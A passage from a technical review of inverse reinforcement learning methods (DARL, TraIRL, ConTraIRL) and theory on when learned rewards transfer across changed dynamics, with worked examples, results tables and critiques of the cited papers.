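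DARL also addresses the discriminator's tendency to forget earlier policies. On Half-Cheetah, Luo and colleagues found that a GAIL discriminator saved at the end of training gave higher rewards to poor runs than to good ones. DARL therefore saves a copy of the discriminator every five iterations over 500 training iterations and averages the rewards from all the saved copies.

DARL and its competitors learned rewards for four simulated bodies, Hopper, Half-Cheetah, Walker2d and Ant, and new policies were then trained while gravity varied between about half and nearly twice the Earth's. Each reward was scored by how often the learned return and the true return moved in the same direction from one policy update to the next. DARL's rewards agreed with the true ones in 91 to 94 per cent of updates. The best competitor reached 65 per cent on Ant, 63 on Half-Cheetah, 87 on Hopper and 74 on Walker2d,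 and state-only AIRL reached between 29 and 61 per cent. The policies trained on DARL's rewards also scored close to those trained on the true reward.

This measure evaluates each reward on the policies that the reward itself produced, so the methods are not compared on the same policies. It also counts a tiny mistake the same as a disastrous one. The change in gravity may also be mild. Luo and colleagues report that DARL did no worse than a GAIL policy copied from the source environment, but if the copied policy still runs well, this is weak evidence that DARL adapts to the change.

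In the ablation, the method with η = 0 learned to run on the original Half-Cheetah but learned nothing when gravity changed. A very large η also hurt performance, because the code lost information that the reward needed.

In the earlier box-lifting example, the choice between a fast and a slow lift contains no information about the next state, so the code can keep it without penalty. The reward can then account for the energy each lift uses.

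The penalty can also favour the wrong reward. In the earlier three-state example, the agent goes from S to the good state G or the bad state D and stays there. Suppose the training data consist of ten-step episodes, half of which go to G. To represent the true reward, the code has to record whether the agent is in G, which gives about 0.76 bits of information about the next state because the agent stays in G. To represent the advantage function, the code only has to record whether the agent is in S and which action it takes, which gives 0.1 bits. The penalty therefore favours the advantage function, which does not transfer.

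The same problem arises whenever a task rewards a lasting property of the state. A runner's speed at one step predicts its speed at the next, so a strong penalty would remove what the task rewards. DARL's results show that a moderate η can work on running tasks. But because η = 0 was enough in the source environment, source scores alone are a poor guide to choosing η.

### One abstract space for several environments

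Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, instead learn a reward from experts in two or more environments. In their example, simulated ants each have a different pair of disabled legs. The ants move their legs differently, but their torsos move in much the same way, so a reward based on the torso should work whichever pair is disabled.

The TraIRL method needs only the states that the experts visit. In the main tests, it received 50 trajectories from each of two source environments. A single encoder compresses states from both environments, and a separate decoder for each environment reconstructs the original states from the codes. Because each decoder specialises in one environment, the codes don't need to include which legs are disabled. A regularisation term also pushes the codes from both environments towards the same normal distribution.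 The separate decoders and the regularisation encourage the two sets of codes to match only indirectly, since no term in the loss explicitly enforces it.

A critic network then estimates the Wasserstein distance between the expert's codes and the learner's codes, which is the smallest average distance the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. A separate network takes the code as input and outputs the reward. As in f-IRL, the algorithm updates the reward network using a covariance, here between the critic's scores and the gradient of the reward. The same reward has to produce expert behaviour in both environments.

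Gui and Doshi trained new policies on the learned reward without any demonstrations from the target environment. They compared TraIRL with AIRL-ME, a version of AIRL for several environments, and with RIME and I2L, two imitation methods designed for changes in dynamics.

| Target | AIRL-ME | RIME | I2L | TraIRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, both legs working | 3,726 | 4,061 | 4,513 | 5,835 | 6,420 |
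| Ant, legs 1 and 3 disabled | 2,098 | 2,191 | 2,585 | 2,918 | 3,369 |
| Ant, legs 0 and 2 disabled | 2,190 | 2,188 | 2,618 | 3,157 | 3,591 |
| Ant, only leg 0 working | 169 | 131 | 150 | 152 | 1,655 |

In the first three rows, TraIRL reached 87 to 91 per cent of the expert's score. When Gui and Doshi changed the encoder's inputs one at a time, forward speed had the largest effect on the code for both the ant and Half-Cheetah. This suggests that the reward is based on the task rather than on a particular gait.

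However, the Half-Cheetah result depends heavily on tuning. The main result uses a weight of 10 for the critic's gradient penalty, a term that keeps the critic's scores from changing too sharply. With a weight of 5, the target score falls from 5,835 to 3,989. With a weight of 1, it falls to 3,228, below all three competitors, but the scores in both source environments are higher than with a weight of 10. Choosing the weight by source scores alone would therefore have led to the worse reward. The paper also gives two target scores for its preferred setting, 5,835 in the tables and 4,746 in the discussion of another hyperparameter. If the lower figure is correct, TraIRL's lead over I2L shrinks to 233 points.

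TraIRL's theory does not guarantee low regret. Gui and Doshi call a reward transferable if the codes visited by a policy trained on it in the source environment are within a Wasserstein distance ε of those visited by the best policy in the target. Their theorem, which follows from the triangle inequality, is that this holds if the source and target experts visit similar codes and the learner matches the source expert. But the definition does not include the policy that the reward produces in the target environment. If an encoder maps every state to the same code, all the distances are zero and the reward counts as perfectly transferable, even though it is constant and a policy can't learn anything from it.

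Gui and Doshi support the first condition by showing that experts in different environments are closer together in codes than in raw states. For Half-Cheetah, the distance between the two source experts falls from 1.37 to 0.36, and their distances to the target expert fall from 2.10 and 2.83 to 0.55 and 0.62. But multiplying all codes by a small number would also shrink every distance, so it is fairer to divide the distance from source to target by the distance between the two sources. For Half-Cheetah, this ratio is 1.5 to 2.1 for raw states and 1.5 to 1.7 for codes. For the ant, it rises from about 1.6 or 1.7 for raw states to between 2.2 and 2.5 for codes, so the target is relatively further away in codes.

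An ablation gives better evidence that the shared code helps. Without the reconstruction and regularisation terms, TraIRL still scored about 4,100 in both source environments, but its score in the target fell to 1,084.

### Separate codes for dynamics and goals

TraIRL assumes that the experts in all environments have the same goal. In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) consider the case where both the dynamics and the goal vary. For example, the source demonstrations might show one Half-Cheetah running forwards with only its front leg working and another walking forwards with only its back leg working. The target is to walk forwards using only the front leg, a combination missing from the source data.

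ConTraIRL trains one encoder for dynamics and another for goals on pairs of expert states. The dynamics encoder learns to produce similar codes for two states with the same dynamics, even if the experts had different goals, and different codes for states with different dynamics. The goal encoder learns to produce similar codes for states with the same goal, even if the dynamics differ, and different codes for states with different goals. Two states count as similar only if they also come from the same phase of the task, which the environment supplies as one of 20 stages such as standing, walking or running. A second loss pushes the learner's states away from the expert's.

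The reward compares the learner's codes with the average expert codes for the same phase ψ:

r̂(s) = Φ_d(s,d) · z_d(ψ) + Φ_g(s,g) · z_g(ψ)

Φ_d and Φ_g are the two encoders, d and g are the labels for the dynamics and the goal, and z_d and z_g are the average expert codes. ConTraIRL therefore stores information about dynamics separately instead of discarding it, and rewards the learner for resembling experts with the same dynamics as well as experts with the same goal.

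In tests on unseen combinations, ConTraIRL reached 93 to 97 per cent of the expert's return on four simulated bodies. Two other imitation methods did nearly as well. PCIL, which learns its reward by contrasting expert and learner states, reached 88 to 92 per cent, and SFM, which matches the expert's long-run behaviour without learning an explicit reward, reached 88 to 90 per cent. TraIRL reached only 50 to 57 per cent, but it matched ConTraIRL when the goal stayed the same. Replacing ConTraIRL's two encoders with one reduced its score to 27 per cent on Ant and just under 60 per cent on Half-Cheetah and Walker2d. Ignoring the phases lowered its score much less, to between 82 and 90 per cent.

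These scores depend on demonstrations from the target, where all methods received 20 per cent of the states from one expert trajectory. On Half-Cheetah, ConTraIRL's score fell from 95 per cent to 53 with 10 per cent of the states, to 27 with 5 per cent, and to 4 with none. Gui and colleagues say that transfer without any target data is outside the scope of their work.

ConTraIRL also trains a policy in the target environment while it is still learning the reward, so the results do not show whether a finished reward would work in a new environment. Its theory shows that, in the ideal case, the target policy matches the average expert codes for its dynamics and goal, but it does not connect those averages to the true reward.

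The method also needs labels for the phases and the dynamics. The phase labels come from hand-written rules that combine measurements such as speed, position and elapsed time, and the rules differ between dynamics. A designer who can write these rules already knows a lot about what progress on the task looks like. The dynamics labels are easier to get. Gui and colleagues inferred them from joint readings with 95.6 per cent accuracy, but they had to know how many kinds of dynamics there were and be able to try random actions in each environment.

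The encoders don't completely separate the goal from the dynamics. A small network could predict the goal from the dynamics code 43.6 per cent of the time (25 per cent by chance) and the dynamics from the goal code 34.5 per cent of the time (20 per cent by chance).

### What one environment cannot reveal

A reward defined on a learned representation is still a reward on the original states and actions. If the expert's behaviour fits both the true reward and a shaped version of it, an encoder can rule out one of them only if that reward can't be expressed in terms of the representation. Demonstrations from one environment provide no evidence that the encoder has ruled out the shaped reward rather than the true one.

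An observer who sees only ants with disabled front legs will always see fast forward motion together with a certain rhythm of the hind legs. A reward for that rhythm therefore explains the expert's behavior as well as a reward for speed does, and an encoder that keeps the rhythm but discards the speed would seem to work just as well in the source environment. Demonstrations from an ant with disabled hind legs would distinguish the two rewards, because that ant runs fast without the rhythm.

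Gui and Doshi trained TraIRL on one environment at a time. A reward learned from a Half-Cheetah with a disabled rear leg scored 4,867 on the same body but 533 on one with a disabled front leg. A reward learned with the front leg disabled scored 5,319 on the same body but 832 on the one with the rear leg disabled.

Training in several environments helps only if they differ in ways that matter for the target. In the last row of the table above, leg 0 was disabled in both source environments and was the only working leg in the target. TraIRL and all its competitors failed. Retraining TraIRL's encoder with a single expert trajectory from the target raised its score from 152 to 1,397, 84 per cent of the expert's. The reward network did not change, so the old reward was still useful once the encoder could recognise good states for the new body.

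### From one robot to another

The ants and cheetahs above keep the same body but lose the use of some legs. Learning a reward from one robot and using it to train another is harder, because the two may have different sensors and joints. The tests in the following table all ran in simulation, and the learners received numerical state readings, not camera images, so changes in appearance played no part.

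| Source of the reward | Target | What changed | Help from the target | Score | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraIRL, ants with two disabled legs | Half-Cheetah | Body and dynamics | One demonstration | 5,379 | 6,420 |
| TraIRL, ants with two disabled legs | Half-Cheetah | Body and dynamics | Knowledge that the goal is high speed | 4,822 | 6,420 |
| TraIRL, robot arm feeding a person | Same arm scratching an itch | Task | Bonus for reaching the goal | −3.8 | −1.2 |
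| ConTraIRL, robot arm with various obstacles and tasks | New combinations of obstacle and task | Combination of obstacle and task | 20 per cent of the states from one demonstration | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The ant's state has 27 numbers and Half-Cheetah's has 17, so the ant's encoder can't take the cheetah's state as input. For the first test, Gui and Doshi kept the ant's reward and critic but trained a new encoder on one cheetah demonstration. The encoder learns to map the demonstrated states to codes that the critic scores highly. To keep the meaning of the codes consistent, they also decoded each cheetah code into an ant state, encoded that state with the ant's encoder, and penalized differences between the two codes. The reward clearly transfers to some extent, but the paper reports no scores for competing methods, so it is unclear how well an imitation method would have done with the same demonstration.

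The version without a demonstration requires someone to specify what a good state looks like. Gui and Doshi took the learner's own records, replaced its low forward speed with a high one, and used the altered states in place of the expert's. A designer who knows that the goal is speed could reward speed directly, so the test is a useful check on the code but gives little reason to use IRL on such a task.

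The feeding test uses AssistiveGym, a simulator in which a Sawyer robot arm helps a person with a disability. The reward came from feeding one person who sat still and another whose tremors moved the target, and the new task was to scratch an itch. Without a bonus for reaching the goal, TraIRL scored −20.1 and I2L −19.6, so neither learned reward alone taught the arm to scratch. With the bonus, TraIRL improved to −3.8 and I2L to −10.1. The learned reward may have acted as a good shaping term, helping the arm move precisely enough to find the bonus. Training on the bonus alone would show how much the learned reward contributed to the score.

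Gui and colleagues used the same simulated arm for feeding, drinking and scratching, with a pillar in one of ten positions. Moving the pillar changes which movements cause a collision. On new combinations of pillar position and task, ConTraIRL succeeded in 62 per cent of attempts, SFM in 31 per cent, PCIL in 25 and TraIRL in 4. The gap in return between ConTraIRL (0.70) and SFM (0.61) was smaller, so average return doesn't fully show the difference between finishing the task and nearly finishing it.

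### Rewards learned from video

A person's hand and a robot's gripper look different and have different dynamics, and a video doesn't record actions in a form the robot could copy. As Gui and colleagues describe it, XIRL (Zakka and colleagues, 2022) learns a visual representation of task progress that doesn't depend on the body performing the task. The reward is based on the distance between the representations of the current state and a goal state. GraphIRL (Kumar and colleagues, 2023) represents the interactions between objects as a graph, so that irrelevant visual details have less influence on a reward learned from varied videos.

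A reward that measures progress can fail when the new robot has to take a different route. Suppose the reward at each step is minus the remaining distance to the goal, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ is 0.9. The demonstrators reached over a barrier, but the new robot's arm is too short, so it has to go around. If it waits at the barrier with a remaining distance of 0.1, its total reward is −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1. If it spends ten steps on a detour at an average distance of 0.5 and then reaches the goal, its total is about −3.3. A robot optimising this reward therefore waits at the barrier forever. With γ = 0.99, the total is −10 for waiting and about −4.8 for the detour, so the robot goes around.

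The reward in this example depends only on the state and identifies the goal correctly. It fails because it contains something like the demonstrators' value function, which reflects how easily they could reach the goal from each state. If the robot can detect when it has reached the goal, a safer design is to give a bonus there and use the progress measure only for potential-based shaping, so that the optimal policies depend only on the bonus.

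### Moving to physical robots

The published tests of DARL, TraIRL and ConTraIRL all ran in simulators, which supply information that a physical robot has to estimate. For example, TraIRL's learned representation responds most to the ant's forward speed, which the simulator reports exactly. A walking robot would have to estimate its speed from noisy sensors, and errors in that estimate would carry over into the reward.

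Training is another obstacle, because a new policy has to practise in the target environment and at first moves almost at random. This would be dangerous for an arm that feeds a person. ConTraIRL also needs such practice while it learns the reward, and one AssistiveGym run took 38 hours on a workstation.

An engineer could avoid this by training the new policy in a simulation of the target robot and then copying it to the real one. But that introduces a second change in dynamics, from the simulation to the real robot, and the learned reward cannot correct for it unless the policy continues to learn on the real robot.

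## When a learned reward is certain to transfer

The robot and simulator tests can only show that a reward worked in the environments tried. If the states and actions are finite and the observer knows the expert's policy exactly, one can work out in advance which changes of dynamics a learned reward will transfer across. Suppose the expert and the planner are both entropy-regularised with the same α and γ, the expert visits every state, and the reward depends on the state and action. Transfer is exact if r̂ and r lead the planner to the same policy in the target environment.

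### The shaping directions of an environment

A noisy expert's policy determines the reward up to a shaping term averaged over the source dynamics. Two operators describe these terms compactly. E takes a function v of the state and copies its value to every action, so (Ev)(s,a) = v(s). P, used as an operator, averages v over the next state, so (Pv)(s,a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′). The shaping terms available under P are then

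U_P = { Ev − γPv : v any function of the state }

or, in the language of linear algebra, the image of E − γP. Choosing v is the same as shaping with the potential Φ = −v. U_P is a linear subspace of the space of all state-action rewards, and the rewards that explain the expert are exactly r plus any element of U_P.

Because γ is below 1, different functions v give different shaping terms, so U_P has one dimension per state. It always contains the constant functions, since v = 1 gives 1 − γ for every state and action.

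Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe U_P as perpendicular to the set of occupancy measures. The agent can only leave a state as often as it enters it, and this balance implies that

Σ η_π(s,a) [ v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ] = E[v(s₀)]

for every policy π. Moving the reward along U_P therefore adds the same amount to every policy's score. But the balance involves P, so a different transition law has a different set of harmless directions.

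In the earlier three-state example, L leads from S to G and R leads from S to D. Raising v(G) by 1 adds 0.1 to the reward in G and subtracts 0.9 from the reward for L in S. If the actions swap destinations, the harmless change subtracts 0.9 from the reward for R in S instead.

### Why only constants are safe

A learned reward gives the right policy under a target law P′ exactly when r̂ − r lies in U_P′. For the reward to transfer to a set of laws, r̂ − r must lie in U_P′ for every P′ in the set. The earlier proof for transfer to all dynamics used very strange environments, such as one where no action ever moves the agent, so it doesn't settle whether a reward could differ from the true one in more ways if it only had to work under dynamics close to the source.

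*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that IRL transfers exactly to every law in a neighbourhood of P, however small, if and only if the expert's behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour restate the result for any full-dimensional set of laws, meaning a set that contains some law and all sufficiently close ones.

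One direction is immediate, because adding a constant never changes the policy. For the other, it is enough to find two laws near P whose subspaces share only the constants. The proof starts with two laws that may be far from P. Number the states from 1 to n and use two actions. Under the first law, action 1 stays put and action 2 moves to the next state, or stays put in state n. The second law swaps the two actions. If a reward change lies in both subspaces, there are functions v and w such that

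(1 − γ) v(s) = w(s) − γ w(s+1) and v(s) − γ v(s+1) = (1 − γ) w(s)

In state n, n takes the place of s+1, so v(n) = w(n). Adding the two equations gives (2 − γ)[v(s) − w(s)] = γ[v(s+1) − w(s+1)], so v and w also agree in state n − 1, and so on back to state 1. Since v = w in every state, either equation reduces to v(s) = v(s+1). So v is constant, and so is the reward change.

The proof then mixes each of these laws with P, giving the extreme law weight τ and P weight 1 − τ. The subspaces for the two mixtures share only the constants if a certain determinant, which is a polynomial in τ, is not zero. The polynomial is not zero at τ = 1, so it has finitely many roots. We can therefore choose a τ that is not a root and is small enough that both mixtures lie in the chosen neighbourhood of P.

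So observing one expert can't guarantee exact transfer, even to a small neighbourhood of P, when the reward class is unrestricted. With 100 states, the expert's policy leaves the reward undetermined in 100 directions, only one of which is the constant shift. More demonstrations don't help, since the result already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly. An algorithm may still return a good reward, but the data don't favour that reward over the others that fit.

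### How much the theorem rules out

By the theorem's standard, transfer fails if the planner's policy differs at all from its policy under the true reward, even if the loss is tiny. Suppose that in the three-state example each action has the other's result 1 per cent of the time. With α = 1, the planner takes R once in about 6,800 visits to S under the true reward, and once in about 8,100 when its reward is the expert's log-policy. The policies differ, but the loss is negligible. A planner without an entropy bonus would choose L under both rewards for any slip probability below one half. So small changes in dynamics can alter the policy, but the regret bound derived earlier limits the resulting loss.

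A full-dimensional set of transition laws allows every free parameter to vary, and with 100 states and 4 actions there are 39,600 of them. If only the slipperiness of a floor changes, the laws form a one-parameter curve. Then r̂ − r only has to lie in the subspace of each law on that curve, and these subspaces may have more in common than the constants.

With a single expert, though, transfer is hard to guarantee even to one target law. Every reward that fits the expert transfers to P′ only if U_P is contained in U_P′. Both spaces have one dimension per state, so they must be equal. They are equal, for example, if actions don't affect the next state under either law.

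### When the reward also depends on the next state

The theorem applies to rewards on states and actions. Rewards on transitions are also ambiguous up to S′-redistribution, and Skalse and colleagues showed that knowing such a reward only up to S′-redistribution is not enough to transfer it to new dynamics.

If the outcome probabilities of every action change, however slightly, then for any target behaviour there is a reward that fits the expert perfectly under P and makes that behaviour optimal under P′. To explain the expert, r̂(s,a,s′) must have the right average over next states under P. Requiring it to have some arbitrary average under P′ as well gives two linear equations for each state and action, in the values of r̂ for the possible next states. These equations have a solution whenever P(·|s,a) and P′(·|s,a) differ.

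For example, suppose an action leads to x or y with probability ½ each, and the true reward is 1 either way. In the target environment, the probabilities are 0.49 and 0.51. A learned reward of 301 for x and −299 for y has the correct average of 1 in the source but an average of −5 in the target. The values have to be this extreme to shift the average by 6 because the dynamics barely changed. Limiting the size of the learned reward therefore gives some protection against small changes in the dynamics, but much less against large ones.

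### Restricting the reward

The two standard ways to determine a state-action reward up to a constant are to restrict the class of rewards and to observe a second expert under different dynamics.

A restriction works if no two rewards in the class differ by a non-constant element of U_P. State-only rewards have this property when the dynamics satisfy the condition of Cao and colleagues discussed earlier. More generally, let the reward be a weighted sum of d chosen features, and let F be the matrix that lists the features of every state and action. If no feature is redundant and

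rank [ F, E − γP ] = d + |S|

then the class meets U_P only at zero, and the expert's policy determines the weights exactly, without even an unknown constant. A designer who knows P can check this on a computer before collecting any demonstrations.

The check doesn't test whether the true reward is in the class. In the earlier example with heavy and light doors, a state-only reward explained the expert's behavior perfectly but failed to transfer, because the true reward depended on the action. Adding features makes the class more likely to contain the true reward, but also more likely to contain a non-constant shaping term.

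### Observing a second expert

Two experts who pursue the same reward under different laws P₁ and P₂ determine it up to the intersection of U_P₁ and U_P₂. Cao and colleagues proved that the reward is then known up to a constant if the laws are sufficiently different. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this into a test that a computer can run, and proves that it is both necessary and sufficient:

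rank [ E − γP₁, E − γP₂ ] = 2|S| − 1

The rank would be 2|S| if the subspaces had nothing in common. They always share the constants, which takes away one.

In the three-state example, an expert with α = 1 prefers L to R by 9 in log-odds. An observer can't tell from this whether G is better than D or L is a better action than R. Under the swapped law, the expert prefers R to L by 9. Let x be the discounted difference in value between G and D, and y the difference in immediate reward between L and R. Then x + y = 9 and x − y = 9, so x = 9 and y = 0, which means L and R have the same immediate reward.

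However, the rank here is 4, and the condition requires 5. The reward for being in S is still unknown. No action leads to S under either law, so the agent's reward from S is the same whatever it does. Suppose r̂ gives 2 in S and is otherwise correct. If L keeps the agent in S in the target environment while R leads to G, then under r̂ staying is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 and leaving is worth 2 + 9 = 11. The agent therefore stays in S forever and loses the 9 it could have earned in G. But for targets that differ only in how often the two actions get swapped, r̂ transfers perfectly.

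Most pairs of transition laws meet the condition. It held in all 100 randomly generated environments in the multiple-experts paper, which had 18 states and 5 actions, and on a 100-cell grid where the two experts faced different amounts of random movement. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the pairs that meet it are dense, so an arbitrarily small change can make any failing pair meet it. In the three-state example, a tiny chance of returning from G to S could raise the rank to 5. The evidence about the reward in S would be correspondingly weak, so meeting the condition guarantees little when the policies are estimated from a finite number of demonstrations. Small errors in the transition laws also matter, because they can change the matrix's rank.

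The second expert can also act in the same environment with a different discount factor. The two experts' behavior then determines the reward up to a constant, even if the reward depends on the action, under the same condition on the dynamics that lets one expert's behavior identify a state-only reward.

### Enough for one target

If the designer knows the target law P₃, a weaker condition is enough. Every reward that fits both experts gives the right policy under P₃ if and only if every change in both U_P₁ and U_P₂ is also in U_P₃. This means that observing a third expert in the target environment would not narrow down the reward any further. The multiple-experts paper states this condition as a comparison of ranks and tests it in two environments that contain a variable the agent cannot influence, where no number of experts can identify the reward up to a constant.

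One example is a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest. The state combines 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of a productivity shock, and the two experts face shocks with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. The rank is 552 instead of the required 799, so 248 directions remain undetermined. The reward nevertheless transfers to a firm whose shocks have a standard deviation of 0.6. If the reward is a weighted sum of three features (output, remaining capital and investment), the two experts' behavior determines all three weights exactly.

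The other is a grid in which wind pushes the agent an extra step in a random direction. The reward learned from four experts transferred to new wind distributions, and adding a fifth brought no improvement. The paper conjectures that the number of experts needed depends on the number of values the wind can take. When the wind is drawn independently at each step, as it was here, a simple argument supports this. Several experts can fail to rule out a shaping term only if changing between their wind distributions shifts the average potential equally in every cell. With k wind directions and k experts whose distributions are linearly independent, any other distribution is a weighted combination of theirs, so changing to it also shifts the average potential equally in every cell, and the shaping term is harmless there too.

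### An expert with a deadline

The impossibility result for a single expert assumes the expert plans over an infinite horizon. Cao and colleagues show that one expert with a deadline can be enough if the reward doesn't change over time and the observer knows the reward for the final state. Such an expert's policy depends on the time left, so observing it is somewhat like observing several experts with different horizons.

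Suppose the expert in the three-state example has one decision left and the final state is worth nothing. It takes L and R equally often, so the two actions earn the same immediate reward. With two decisions left, it takes L about 71 per cent of the time, which is log-odds of 0.9. Dividing by γ gives a reward in G that is 1 higher than in D.

This determines the whole reward up to a constant only if the expert could be in any state at some single time and its actions lead to sufficiently varied patterns of visits. In deterministic environments, a long enough horizon guarantees both conditions if the agent can get from any state to any other and no number greater than 1 divides the length of every possible round trip.

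### Experts who never take second-best actions

All of these results depend on the expert taking every action with some probability. Entropy regularisation ensures this because the marginal bonus for raising an action's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call regularisers with this property steep. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a default policy that uses every action is also steep, but some other regularisers are not.

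Suppose a problem has a single state and two actions, with rewards 0 and 2. As with the robot's two paths, an entropy-regularised expert with α = 1 chooses the better action 88 per cent of the time, which determines the reward difference exactly. If the entropy bonus is replaced with a penalty of half the sum of the squared probabilities, the expert always chooses the better action, which is consistent with any difference of 1 or more. Without regularisation, the same behaviour is consistent with any difference of 0 or more.

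This also limits the multiple-experts paper's claim that its results hold for any strongly convex regulariser. The squared penalty is strongly convex, and the rank condition always holds with a single state, yet two such experts would not determine the difference in reward between the actions. The claim also needs the assumption that the experts use every action.

A restriction on the expert's behaviour has a similar effect. Suppose a safety rule limits the better action to 75 per cent of the time. The entropy-regularised expert then chooses it 75 per cent of the time, and an observer who doesn't know about the rule infers a reward difference of log 3 ≈ 1.1. In an environment without the rule, a planner with this inferred reward still chooses the better action 75 per cent of the time, instead of the 88 per cent that the true reward would produce. An observer who knows the rule learns only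 that the difference is at least 1.1.

Perfect experts provide only inequalities of this kind. An undetermined reward can then vary without limit in some directions, for example by making an unused action ever worse, and comparing subspaces no longer determines what transfers. No number of perfect experts can rule out the all-zero reward. Cao and colleagues cite Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, who showed that demonstrations in suitably chosen environments can still determine a state-only reward up to an additive constant and a scale factor. Another approach, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute to Metelli and colleagues (2021), is to describe the whole set of feasible rewards instead of picking one.

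## How much regret remains when demonstrations are limited

The exact results assume that the learner knows each expert's policy perfectly. With a finite number of demonstrations, it can only find a reward that nearly explains the experts, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow a margin of error. A learned reward r̂ is ε-transferable to a set of transition laws if, under every law in the set, the optimal policy for r̂ has a regret of at most ε. The experts and the planner use the same α, and all scores include the entropy bonus.

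The fit to the demonstrations is measured in the same way. An expert is ε̂-optimal for r̂ if its score under r̂ is within ε̂ of the best possible. The question is how small ε̂ has to be to guarantee a given ε.

### Two experts and a reversed reward

Their Example 3.3 has states 0 and 1, two actions, γ = 0.9 and α = 1, and the agent starts in either state with equal probability. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first expert's environment, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75. In the second expert's environment, this probability is 0.25, except that action 0 in state 0 leads back to state 0 with probability 0.25 + β. Suppose the learner returns the true reward with its sign reversed, so that the reward is −1 in state 1.

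The first expert's actions have no effect, so it takes each action equally often under either reward. The second expert's choice matters only in state 0. If β = 0.01, action 1 in that state raises the chance of reaching state 1 by one percentage point, and the expert takes it 50.2 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent under the reversed reward. Telling the two rewards apart with reasonable confidence takes about 200,000 decisions in state 0. Scored with the reversed reward, the first expert is exactly optimal and the second falls short of optimal by only about 0.0001.

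The rank condition from the previous section holds for every β above 0, so knowing both policies exactly would determine the reward up to a constant. In practice, the reversed reward looks like an excellent solution.

In the third environment, the agent stays in state 1 forever once it gets there. In state 0, action 1 leads to state 1 and action 0 stays put. A planner with the true reward takes action 1 about 79 per cent of the time, and a planner with the reversed reward about 4 per cent. The second planner loses 9.6 if it starts in state 0 and nothing if it starts in state 1, which gives the average of 4.81 that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report. (Their printed formula for this environment puts the choice in state 1 instead. That version would cost only about 1.1, so it is probably a misprint.)

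### Angles between environments

The rank condition only distinguishes between zero and nonzero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with the principal angles between the subspaces U_P, each of which contains the shaping terms that an expert's behaviour under P cannot rule out. The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen. For example, a floor and a ramp share a line, so their first angle is 0, and their second is the slope of the ramp.

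Every U_P contains the constant rewards, so the first angle between two transition laws is always 0. The second, θ₂, is positive exactly when the rank condition holds. In the example, θ₂ is about 0.4 degrees for β = 0.01 and 36 degrees for β = 0.75, the largest possible value. The angle has little to do with how different the environments look. At β = 0 the two laws send the agent to opposite states most of the time, but their subspaces are identical because actions have no effect under either law.

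A lemma connects regret to the distance between rewards. Let d_P(r̂, r) be the distance between r̂ and r after removing the part of their difference that lies in U_P. The loss from optimising one of the two rewards when the other is the true one then satisfies

(σ/2) d_P(r̂, r)² ≤ loss ≤ (1/2η) d_P(r̂, r)²

where η and σ are positive constants that depend on the problem. The lower bound applies to the experts. If they are nearly optimal for r̂, then r̂ must be close to r apart from shaping under the source laws. The upper bound applies to the target, where r̂ has to be close to r apart from shaping under P′. In the example with β = 0.01, the distance between the reversed reward and the true one is 0 under the first law, about 0.013 under the second and 1.51 under the third.

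The lower bound needs a steep regulariser, so it does not hold for perfect experts.

With two experts, each set of demonstrations confines the reward to a narrow band around a subspace. If the subspaces cross at a small angle, the bands overlap over a long stretch, and the learned reward can lie anywhere in it. The far end of the overlap is 1/sin(θ₂/2) times as far from the true reward as the edge of a single band. This factor is about 3 at 36 degrees and about 300 at 0.4 degrees. Theorem 3.10 squares it. If both experts are ε̂-optimal for r̂, then r̂ is ε-transferable to all transition laws with

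ε = ε̂ / [ η σ sin²(θ₂/2) ]

A single expert can only support transfer to nearby laws. Theorem 3.11 gives, for a target law P′,

ε = (2/η) max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max }

where D is the largest distance between two rewards in the class and θ_max is the largest principal angle between P and P′. More demonstrations reduce the first term but leave the second unchanged. This agrees with the earlier result that one expert can't guarantee exact transfer, and adds that the loss shrinks with the square of the angle. The angle is small if the laws are close, since sin θ_max is at most γ/(1 − γ) · √(|S|/|A|) times the size of the difference between the two transition matrices, measured by the spectral norm.

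### Very large constants

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour multiply scores by 1 − γ, which turns them into averages per step. In the two-state example, if the reward class contains all rewards between −1 and 1, the bound in Theorem 3.11 for one expert is smaller than the worst possible loss only when θ_max is below about 0.4 degrees.

For two experts at the best angle of 36 degrees, ε is about 10¹⁹ times ε̂, so guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 per step requires an ε̂ of about 10⁻²⁰. The number of demonstrations in the sample bound grows with 1/ε̂², so the guarantee would need more than 10⁴⁰ demonstrations. But about 15 decisions are enough to tell the second expert's reward from the reversed reward at this angle, because the expert takes action 1 in state 0 about 71 per cent of the time and would take it 23 per cent of the time under the reversed reward.

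Most of the gap comes from σ, which has to allow for the least likely action of any expert in the class. An entropy-regularised expert's probability of taking a bad action falls exponentially with the long-term loss from that action, so the constant contains a factor exp(2R/(α(1 − γ))), where R is the largest reward. Here that is e²⁰, or about 500 million. With the Tsallis entropy as the regulariser, the probability falls more slowly and the overall constant drops to about 10¹³. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large, and note that their conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary.

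The experiments use a 6 × 6 grid where wind pushes the agent one extra cell with probability β. One expert faces a north wind and the other an equally strong east wind. The true reward assigns +1 or −1 to ten random state-action pairs. The learner receives between 1,000 and a million 100-step trajectories from each expert. The target environments are a grid with a south wind and a windless grid in which every action moves the agent in a different direction than it does in the experts' grids.

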